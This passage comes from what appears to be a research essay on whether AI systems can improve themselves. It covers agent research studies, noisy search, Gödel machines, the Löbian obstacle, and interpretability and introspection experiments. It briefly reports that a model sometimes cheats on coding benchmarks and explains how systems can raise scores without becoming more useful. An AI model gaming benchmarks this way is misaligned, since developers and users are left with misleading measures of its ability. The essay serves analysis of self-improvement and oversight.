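The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing machines without help, which surprised most of the twelve collaborators the team had asked for predictions. Their research decisions were much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. AI tools reviewed both agents' work many times and identified most of the flaws the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach.

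The study is small and open to bias, since it included only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same problems.

### Why the agents failed

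A shortage of experiments is not a convincing explanation. In the two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol did run out of money, but only because it spent most of it on many small tests in the first two days. The original authors had months and far more GPU time, so more resources might have helped somewhat. But the reviewers mainly criticized which experiments the agents chose and what they concluded from them.

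Poor judgement explains more of what happened. The agents abandoned promising ideas after weak tests, persisted with unpromising ones, and treated a fatal criticism much like a minor one. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief. Good ideas alone would not have been enough, since Epoch found that models that knew SDPO still couldn't reproduce its full gain.

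The people who succeeded at these tasks had no complete theory of neural networks, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why the agents failed. The agents were also studying other models, so their failures don't show how well they understand their own design. But judgement and understanding overlap, because a researcher with good judgement can often predict which change will help before testing it, and self-understanding is the ability to make such predictions about one's own design. These agents had a way to search, computing power and plenty of feedback, but they still got stuck because their guesses were poor. So search seems to need at least this practical kind of understanding, even if it may not need a theory.

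The results are a poor basis for long-term forecasts for several reasons. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 as their main model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch tested the same restricted version, Fable 5's failure on that task is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, told Schlak that he saw a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five.

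Self-improvement might not require open-ended research either. Agents have already beaten human experts at two tasks with a clear score: speeding up the training of small language models, and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the development of leading models consists of such tasks. If most of it does, AI could improve itself a lot by search alone.

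### Where trial and scoring breaks down

Search works best when the score is exact. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a nearly ideal case. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians try to lower the proven upper bound on ω. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for such proofs, and each version took about five hours to run on one GPU. The researchers then recalculated the result with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) argues that search also suits kernels, because a computer can automatically check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs.

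Most scores in AI research are noisier. Suppose a new training method makes no difference, but random variation typically moves each run's score up or down by one point. The best of 20 runs will then look almost two points better than the old method. A search that keeps the highest score will collect many such false improvements, even without the deliberate fishing that Epoch found.

Scores can also measure the wrong thing. Evolution largely avoids this problem because survival isn't a stand-in for something else. But a coding benchmark is a stand-in for being a useful programmer, so a system under pressure to raise its score may learn to do so without becoming more useful. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged in the documentation that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

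An AI judge could provide scores where no automatic test exists. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, which suggests that AI may be better at recognising bad research than at avoiding it. If so, developers might make quick progress by training agents against such a judge. But both projects produced bad papers, so the reviewer may reject everything. The human authors also judged the papers more harshly than the reviewer, whose typical verdict was "weak reject".

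Noisy scores add to the computing time that trials require, because each version must be run many times. If scores vary by about 2% from run to run and a change is worth 1%, it takes roughly 32 runs of each version to be fairly confident that the change helps. A change worth 0.5% takes about 128. As the large improvements run out, the number of runs needed to confirm the remaining ones rises quickly. Repeating runs this often is practical for a kernel that finishes in a fraction of a second, but not for training a large model. OpenRSI, a project that tests agents on realistic model development, lists 18,432 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for a single run of its pre-training task. That would be enough for about 3,700 of the five-hour matrix trials.

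Complexity can also slow down search. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of clashing with each of the system's other parts, and any clash ruins it. About 37% of changes survive with 100 other parts, fewer than 1% with 500, and only about one in 23,000 with 1,000. Real systems are less fragile than this, but the example shows why replacing understanding with trials doesn't necessarily remove the complexity brake. As the system grows, more trials can fail for each one that succeeds, unless the system knows enough about its design to avoid most clashes beforehand.

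Researchers can save money by running trials on small models, but the gains may not carry over to larger ones. Suppose the error of models trained with an old recipe falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computation. A new recipe starts with 5% less error, but its error falls by only 8% each time. The new recipe is better in small trials and slightly better with a hundred times the computation, but worse with a thousand times.

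A good theory of training might predict this. Without one, researchers have to test both recipes at several sizes and extrapolate. OpenRSI's pre-training task takes this approach with models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion weights. If the training data grows in proportion to the model's size, that range covers roughly a twentyfold increase in computation, over which the new recipe's lead would shrink from 5% to about 2%. A careful researcher could notice the trend, but a search that kept whichever recipe had the lower error would choose the wrong one.

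## Whether a system can understand and trust its own design in principle

A self-improving system needs good guesses about what a change to its design will do. Some philosophers and logicians have argued that such guesses have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Those limits could slow self-improvement, depending on what they rule out.

### Can a mind hold a full account of itself?

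The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on how the brain produces perception, that no mind can fully explain itself. He treated explanation as a kind of sorting, in which the mind distinguishes the way a thing is from all the other ways it could have been. A machine that sorts objects by ten yes-or-no properties needs 1,024 bins. Hayek concluded that whatever does the sorting must be more complex than the things it sorts, so a brain could explain only things simpler than itself.

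Hayek's argument was about explanation in full detail. He accepted that people might learn the principle on which the brain works, and thought it logically possible that they could use it to build a machine that predicts what a brain will do. Similarly, an AI that knows the principle on which it works may be able to improve its design without knowing all the detail, even if its successors are more complex than it is.

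In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether our brains might be too weak to understand themselves. A giraffe's brain works on much the same principles as ours, but no giraffe will ever understand them. People might be just below the level of intelligence needed to understand them, or just above it. Hofstadter doubted that anyone could know their own brain in every detail, but saw no reason why people couldn't learn how brains work in general, as they have with car engines. If he was right, the principles don't get harder to understand as the brain that uses them gets better. In the earlier model of ability and difficulty, q would be close to zero for this kind of knowledge, at least while new designs keep to the old principles.

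Another argument is about size. An agent that modelled the world in every detail would have to model itself too, and that part of the model alone would be as big as the agent. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, infer that real agents have to rely on models small enough to fit inside the world they describe.

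Even so, a system can hold a complete description of itself, provided that it rebuilds part of the description when needed. Here is an instruction that does this in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces a full copy of it. Programmers call a program that prints its own code in this way a quine. An AI can do something even easier and read its design from a disk. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at two bytes each.

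A system can therefore have a complete copy of its design without understanding it. Improving a design also doesn't require a complete copy. Engineers improve engines without tracking every molecule because they know the few quantities that determine whether a change helps. Finding out whether neural networks have such quantities requires studying the networks themselves, since we can't infer it from Hayek's argument or the one about size.

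### The Gödel machine

Even a system that understood its design fairly well might require certainty before changing it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system with this requirement. One part of its program works on the machine's task, and another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal, the resources its actions use, and what it knows about its environment.

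The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program and tries to prove, for each one, that making it now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search. As soon as the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

A proof that the machine should switch now already accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, because it compares switching with continuing to search. So if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, relative to those axioms and to its way of searching. The machine doesn't always need to calculate the utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

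In practice, such proofs would be rare, partly because finding them takes so long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests small programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20 of the time. If that program needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes at least 10^23 steps, or about three years on a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second. Each extra instruction makes the search ten times as long. Schmidhuber calls this searcher optimal because the delay factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. He expects the machine to replace it with something faster, but the machine has to find its first proof with the slow version.

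The other difficulty is that to prove a new architecture will make a network more useful, the machine would need axioms about its future data and tasks, and a way to deduce the result of training. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. He also concedes that a realistic machine can't benefit from improvements that it can't prove useful within its limits of time and memory. He isn't troubled by improvements that have no proof at all, since people "cannot do much either" in such cases. That underrates people, who routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

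Proofs may come to take much less effort to produce. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring systems that can modify themselves to attach a proof to each modification, and thinks progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. It looks most promising for claims about code, such as that a faster matrix program always returns the same answer as the old one. It would help much less with the claim that a successor will be a better scientist, because nobody knows how to write that as a theorem.

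### Why a system cannot prove its successor trustworthy

Faster proof search would not remove another problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and named the Löbian obstacle. It arises when a system that relies on proofs wants to build a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse it for agents much like Gödel machines. The reasoning goes as follows:

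1. The agent takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The successor may be more intelligent, so the agent can't predict which actions it will choose.
3. The agent does know that the successor will depart from the default only when it has a proof in T. To conclude that those actions will be good, the agent needs the premise that whatever T proves is true.
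4. T can't prove this premise. If it could, it could also prove that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself.

The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the problem affects individual statements too. T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions was good, which is usually impossible because some of them are bad.

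Adding the premise to T as an axiom lets T prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of too much trust with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will still get pressed, so it waits. Each later self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

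The obstacle also applies to Gödel machines, and Fallenstein and Soares point out an odd further complication. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. It therefore can't rule out that, if it leaves its code alone, an inconsistency will let it "prove" that some action is best, and that the action will happen to be the best one. As a result, it can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than leaving the code alone.

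The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, and it is the same for a small program as for an enormous one, as long as both use proofs in this way. Unlike the complexity brake, it does not come from complexity.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its predecessor. T0 is a standard proof system, T1 adds the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can justify building a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites its descendant uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfying, but a designer could start much higher than T7. If each rewrite raised capability by 10%, an agent that started with T145 could become a million times more capable by the time its descendants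 reached T0. This approach limits the number of rewrites but doesn't make each one slower than the last.

Fallenstein found another solution, an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each can prove the next reliable, so the rewrites never have to stop. These proofs establish reliability only for statements of a certain form, such as "at every time t, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", where a computer can check the claim for each t. With some mathematical restrictions on the goal and the environment, an agent can put its comparison of two actions into this form. Fallenstein and Soares still regard the general problem as open.

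No real system needs certainty, so one possible fix is to replace proofs with probabilities. But a probabilistic system that Christiano and others designed for this purpose had almost the same procrastination problem. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

Designers could also keep the top level of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on the obstacle, suggests assuming a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm that is general enough for the AI beneath it to become very powerful. No agent would then have to vouch for a new version of the fixed part. This would restore what Yudkowsky calls a protected level, which improves other things but never itself. How much this would limit self-improvement depends on how much of the possible improvement lies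 in the fixed part.

Finally, a system can rely on tests instead of proofs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to rely entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because the logic makes clear where reasoning about a more intelligent successor can go wrong.

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that testing a design before trusting it is the slowest part of self-improvement, because the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the system's complexity. For example, ten on-off variables have 1,024 combinations, while thirty have more than a billion. He concludes that a more complex AI will need exponentially more tests for hidden faults, or will accumulate bugs and become unreliable.

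The difficulty of understanding a design would outgrow any fixed power of the number of variables only for a system that insists on checking close to every combination of them. Engineers of operating systems and aircraft instead test the likely cases, isolate the parts from one another, and repair what fails. That leaves a risk of serious faults, which is a good reason for caution with a self-improving AI, but it lets development continue.

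### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a system needs some minimum of self-knowledge for its self-improvement to last. They start from John von Neumann's idea that below some critical size a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, while above that size it can build machines as complex as itself or more so. He also showed that a machine could reproduce itself if it carried a description of itself, much as a quine does.

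Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace reproduction with introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. Their model program recovers its own code, runs it on an internal simulator for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified version of the code. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. Their "introspection threshold" conjecture is that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this structure.

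One proof concerns a program that can make any chosen change to any part of its own code, leave the rest as it was, and still have this ability afterwards. It shows that such a program must contain a working body, a description from which it can rebuild that body, and machinery that expands the description. The reasoning is that the program could also choose to change nothing and write out its entire code, so it must have access to all of it. A finite program can't contain a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so it has to store a description and expand it.

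The proof assumes that nobody supplies the program with its own code, and that the program computes each change itself instead of undergoing random mutations or edits by someone else. The first assumption fits AI development poorly, because an agent can read its training code from a file. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a system with such help needs no internal description of itself, but they no longer count it as autonomous. That definition of autonomy is reasonable, but the help is very easy to provide, and a system that receives it could improve just as fast.

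Most self-improvement also requires far less than the ability to make any possible change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved substantially without changing its model's weights. And a program can have the required structure without understanding itself in any useful sense. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a program above the threshold can eventually turn itself into any other program, but the method in their proof accepts every change and goes through every possible string in order of length. Reaching a string of 100 bits would take more than 10^30 steps.

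They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Their model avoids the problem by judging only a limited number of simulated steps. Schmidhuber had already argued similarly that a Gödel machine with a limited life has to deal with only a limited number of events, so the infinite range of cases in Rice's theorem mostly doesn't matter to it.

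Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that current language models have not crossed the threshold, but they base this on their assessment of the models' architecture, not on the theorem. They leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. If it is gradual, the result would closely resemble Martin's model, in which the share of its intelligence that a system can apply to itself rises along an S-curve.

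### Do any of these limits imply an exponent?

One result limits how fast a self-improving program's algorithmic complexity, the length of its shortest possible description, can grow. If a program and its successors run without outside data or random numbers, anyone could reconstruct the millionth version from the first version's code and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. The program's complexity can therefore rise by little more than 20 bits in a million rounds, and by about 30 in a billion. The data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney published a limit of this kind in 2010, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite it as one of the constraints on self-improvement.

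This result does not rule out takeoff, because a program can become far more capable without much increase in its algorithmic complexity. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. The shortest description of its trained network is no longer than its training program plus the random numbers used in training. Nearly all of its skill came from computation, which algorithmic complexity does not measure. If capability were the same thing as algorithmic complexity, the result would rule out takeoff for a closed system. Each additional bit would take about twice as many rounds as the one before, which is slower growth than the growth equation allows for any value of ε, even a negative one. Real AI systems also take in data from outside, so they are not closed.

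The other results don't include a growth rate, but the equation can describe one way that requiring proof could affect growth. Suppose a system would grow at a rate of kA^(1+ε) if it adopted every improvement it found, but it adopts only those it can prove useful. If these are always 1% of the total, and the improvements are all of similar size, k falls to 1% of its original value and ε stays the same, so growth takes 100 times as long.

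The demand changes ε only if the share changes as capability grows. If the share falls as A^(−m), ε drops by m, just as it does when a system gradually loses its understanding of its own design. With ε = 0.1, growth would return to almost exactly exponential if the share halved with each thousandfold gain in capability. But the share could also rise, because a more capable system is probably better at finding proofs, and growth would then accelerate more. Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't determine m or even its sign, because they concern what a system can prove at all, not how much work the proofs take.

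## How well AI systems are understood today, by people and by themselves

Finding out how much work it takes to understand a neural network requires experiments as well as logic. If each better design is harder to understand, the share of a network's behaviour that anyone can explain should fall as networks grow. Most studies so far have instead measured how much people, or the models themselves, can explain about a single network, which is simpler.

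### Tracing a computation inside a network

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt. A single activation usually means little, because the network uses it for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or text in Portuguese.

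*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes a way to follow features through a calculation:

1. Researchers train a "replacement model", which imitates the original network but does part of the work with features instead of unlabelled numbers.
2. They run a prompt through it, record which features become active, and name them by looking at other texts that activate them.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the final answer, and draw the result as an "attribution graph".
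4. They change some of the features in the original network and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph might show that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help activate features for Austin. If researchers replace the Texas features with California ones and the model answers "Sacramento", they have good evidence that the model worked out the state before the capital.

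Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short, simple prompts, a graph captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph. One person spending three hours on each of 10,000 prompts would need about 15 years of full-time work, and about 7,500 of the prompts would still lack a satisfying explanation.

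One reason the graphs failed was that they did not fully explain attention, the operation that moves information from one word to another. They showed the effects of attention but not why the network attended to one word rather than another. For many prompts this was the most important part of the computation, so the graph was useless. The researchers later developed a way to add the missing information and demonstrated it on several such cases.

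The figure of a quarter is rough because it rests on the researchers' own judgement about prompts they had picked. It also can't show whether understanding lags behind complexity. That would require using the same method on increasingly large networks to see whether the share falls.

Newer methods leave more of the explaining to AI and measure success differently, so they don't directly update that figure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words. Nobody knows the correct description beforehand, so a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text. According to Anthropic's summary of the method, a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is accurate.

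This saves a great deal of human work, but an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two copies could in principle settle on phrases that carry the right information but that a human reader would misinterpret. And a description of what the network represents at one point doesn't explain how the network arrived at that representation.

### Can a model notice its own activations?

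Language models learn from human writing, which is full of introspection, so they can describe their inner workings convincingly whether or not the descriptions are true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting concepts in Claude models and asking whether they could detect them.

To plant the concept "ocean", for example, he recorded the model's activations on a prompt about the ocean and subtracted its average activations on prompts about other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation, where he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

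Claude Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept in about 20% of trials when the concept was planted at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. Planting concepts didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so the result wasn't due to a general tendency to agree. But the ability was fragile. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its responses suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

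*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how this works in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance in the activations and switch off later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on a largely separate mechanism in later layers. In related experiments, open models often detected a disturbance but named the wrong concept, typically a common, concrete one such as "apple".

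In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such experiments demonstrate introspection. They repeated the test on open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the two situations apart when the prompt offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer. They may have detected only that something was odd, not that anyone had changed their activations.

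Singh and colleagues also re-examined an earlier test, in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Models can do this fairly well, but so can a simple classifier that sees only the words. When the researchers arranged the labels so they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

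Singh and colleagues argue only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. The dispute matters less for self-improvement than it might seem, because detecting a planted concept takes far less understanding than predicting the effects of a change to one's own design.

A model may also be able to report on only a small part of its workings. In July 2026 Anthropic described a set of representations in Claude, the "J-space", that the model can use flexibly for many tasks. Once "France" is active there, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it lost its higher-order abilities but still conversed normally. So even a perfect report on the J-space would leave out most of what the network does.

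### Can a model predict what a change will do?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the kind of self-understanding that matters for improvement. They gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the beginning of a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of". Then they replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed from "France" and, if so, to what. They trained both a copy of Qwen and a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict these outcomes.

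In a second task, the question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen could predict almost nothing about how it would respond to these changes, but after training it predicted its own responses better than a different model of about the same size did.

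Li and colleagues also trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, and a more capable model did not do better than the 8B model itself. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 8B model scored 76 on its own features. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 74 with extra help translating between the two networks' activations, and 64 without it. The 8B model's lead was much wider on whole activations than on single features.

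But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the same model, scored 77. Li and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from having similar activations. If that holds more widely, a system might understand a successor almost as well as itself when their activations are similar, but lose much of this advantage when the successor has a very different architecture. A series of small improvements would then be easier to understand than one radical redesign.

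Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, which could make its explanations out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that this didn't happen in its experiments. Although the training explanations described the original model, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. A separately trained explainer matched the changed model 78.5% of the time, less often than the changed model's own explanations did. This is mildly encouraging for a system that must keep understanding itself as its design changes, though fine-tuning is a much smaller change than a new generation.

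Models have some of this advantage even in their ordinary explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to altered questions. For example, a model predicts that an employee will soon quit and explains why. The observer then guesses what the model would say if the employee had more education and had worked there longer. In all five model families, the model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families.

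These results make it harder to argue that neural networks are completely opaque to themselves. But all the predictions are about the effects of changing a prompt or some activations. An AI that redesigns its successor has to predict the effects of changing a training recipe, which alters every weight in the network. A model could do very well on all these tests and still be unable to predict whether a new learning rule would help.

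### AI agents as interpretability researchers

An AI can also study a network from the outside, as human researchers do. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten AI agents do this. Each agent was given a concept, such as Turkish, tax filing or a job posting, and had to find the feature that best represented it among the 131,072 in a layer of the model Gemma 2 9B. The agent wrote test sentences, looked at which features they activated, and revised the sentences until it was ready to choose.

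Tan and colleagues compared the agents' choices over 20 concepts with features experts had picked. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, and the experts scored 85.6. The overall score averages three parts, and the gap differed a lot between them.

- For choosing a feature that responds to the concept and not to similar texts, the best agent scored 92.9 and the experts 98.9.
- For choosing a feature that steers the model towards the concept when researchers strengthen it, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.
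- The last part measures how strongly the feature responds compared with the experts' choice, which scores 100 by definition. The best agent scored 75.4.

The agents were good at finding features that go along with a concept but much worse at finding features that cause the model to write about it. This is a serious weakness for self-improvement, which depends on knowing causes. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed sensible tests but then misread the results, much like the research agents that abandoned good ideas after weak tests.

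Finding one feature is a small part of interpretability, and an agent that has to explain a whole computation is harder to score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's agreement with human explanations can hide serious problems, because often no explanation is clearly correct, and the agent might have seen the human one in its training data.

AI seems to be better at checking this kind of research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built agents that check the code and data behind interpretability papers as well as the text. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues that the human reviewers missed. Better checking could make automated interpretability more reliable, but someone still has to come up with the right explanation.

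### Does self-understanding grow with capability?

In the model of ability and difficulty, p describes how fast the ability to understand designs grows with capability. The planted-concept experiments give mixed evidence about p. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested, did best, but he found no strong link between capability and performance among the other seven. Singh and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 70B would count as considerably more introspective on this test than the Claude model Lindsey tested, which is a reason to doubt that the test measures introspection.

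Training may affect results on introspection tests more than capability does. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the base version of Gemma, before it was trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a planted concept about as often when there was none as when there was one. The assistant version made no false claims, but it detected only 10.8% of concepts planted at a moderate strength. When researchers removed the activation pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false claims in 7.3% of trials with no planted concept. So training as an assistant gave the model the ability to tell when a concept had been planted, but the refusal behaviour it also learned hid much of that ability. A model that appears more introspective may just be more willing to report what it detects.

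The clearest evidence of a trend comes from Tan and colleagues, whose agents' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model capability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the index put the models in the same order. Every agent studied the same network, so the difficulty stayed constant and only the agents' ability varied. This suggests that p is above zero, at least for studying other networks.

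The ranking doesn't give p a value, because a ranking can't show how fast ability grows, and neither the index nor the benchmark score has a natural unit. It also gives no information about q, the rate at which difficulty grows. Measuring q would require giving the same agent increasingly large networks to study. Li and colleagues leave open how the size of the explainer and the complexity of its target affect self-explanation. So there is some evidence that ability rises, but not that it rises faster than difficulty.

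### Has understanding made models better?

If understanding drives progress, discoveries about how networks work should sometimes lead to better designs. This has happened, although the best-known examples needed only a partial understanding.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used small tests of this kind of recall to find out why state space models, an alternative to attention that needs less computation, were worse at language. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply the missing abilities. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.6, about 5% lower than the 20.6 of a standard network.

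In another example, dropping the oldest words of a long conversation to save memory makes language models fail badly. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that this happens because models give a lot of attention to the first few words of a text, even when those words mean little. Keeping those words in memory let models run stably over millions of words, up to 22 times as fast as an alternative that repeatedly recalculated recent activations. This made the models more efficient, though no better at reasoning.

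In both cases, researchers used their knowledge of one mechanism to choose which change to try, and they still tested the change by experiment. But it is hard to say how much of AI's progress came about this way, since trial and error might have led to the same designs a little later. Two examples also can't show whether such discoveries become more or less valuable as networks grow.

### Could automated interpretability speed up self-improvement?

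*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 post, argues that interpretability could lead to an explosion even if training remains slow and expensive. An AI that became good enough at interpretability to work out which algorithms its own weights implement could write them as ordinary code, replace parts of its network with that code, and then improve the code directly. It would become something like Yudkowsky's seed AI, and would no longer need a huge training run for each improvement.

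This would avoid the complexity of the weights, which is the main obstacle for a network that edits itself. If each new version were also written as clear code, difficulty might rise slowly, and q would be small. The author concludes that developers shouldn't let an AI examine its own weights or let intelligent machines automate interpretability.

Researchers have taken the first step on a small scale. They trained a network to do modular addition (addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock) and then worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network used a roundabout method with many multiplications, whereas a programmer can do the same job in a few lines of code. The author argues that training can find only algorithms it can reach by small steps, so deliberately designed ones might be much better.

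A commenter with long experience of neural networks replied that arithmetic is a poor guide to the rest of thinking, because it has a known, exact solution and there is nothing more to learn. In planning, by contrast, a short program can search through possible plans, but it needs good estimates of which ones are promising, and those estimates draw on a vast amount of knowledge. The commenter thought that networks already store and use such knowledge quite efficiently, and that turning them into fixed code would make it harder for them to keep learning.

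The author admitted that the efficiency of the resulting code was perhaps the shakiest assumption. The argument is also weaker because AI systems don't need interpretability to get the easiest of these gains. A language model that is bad at arithmetic can call a calculator or write a short program without knowing how its own weights add numbers. Nobody knows how to write code for most of what remains in the network.

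Interpretability could still speed up self-improvement more modestly, by suggesting better training recipes, as it did with H3. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, which summarises a talk at MIT, argues that most research into how networks work will lead to more capable AI, not better oversight. But it also gives a reason why an AI might still find it difficult to understand itself. An advanced AI would keep learning from its surroundings and do much of its thinking with outside tools and records, so it would have to understand those as well as its weights to predict its own behaviour.

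## What the evidence says about the exponent

Most estimates of the exponent start from Charles Jones's research equation, in which λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. With A as the efficiency of AI software and L as the amount of research labour, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

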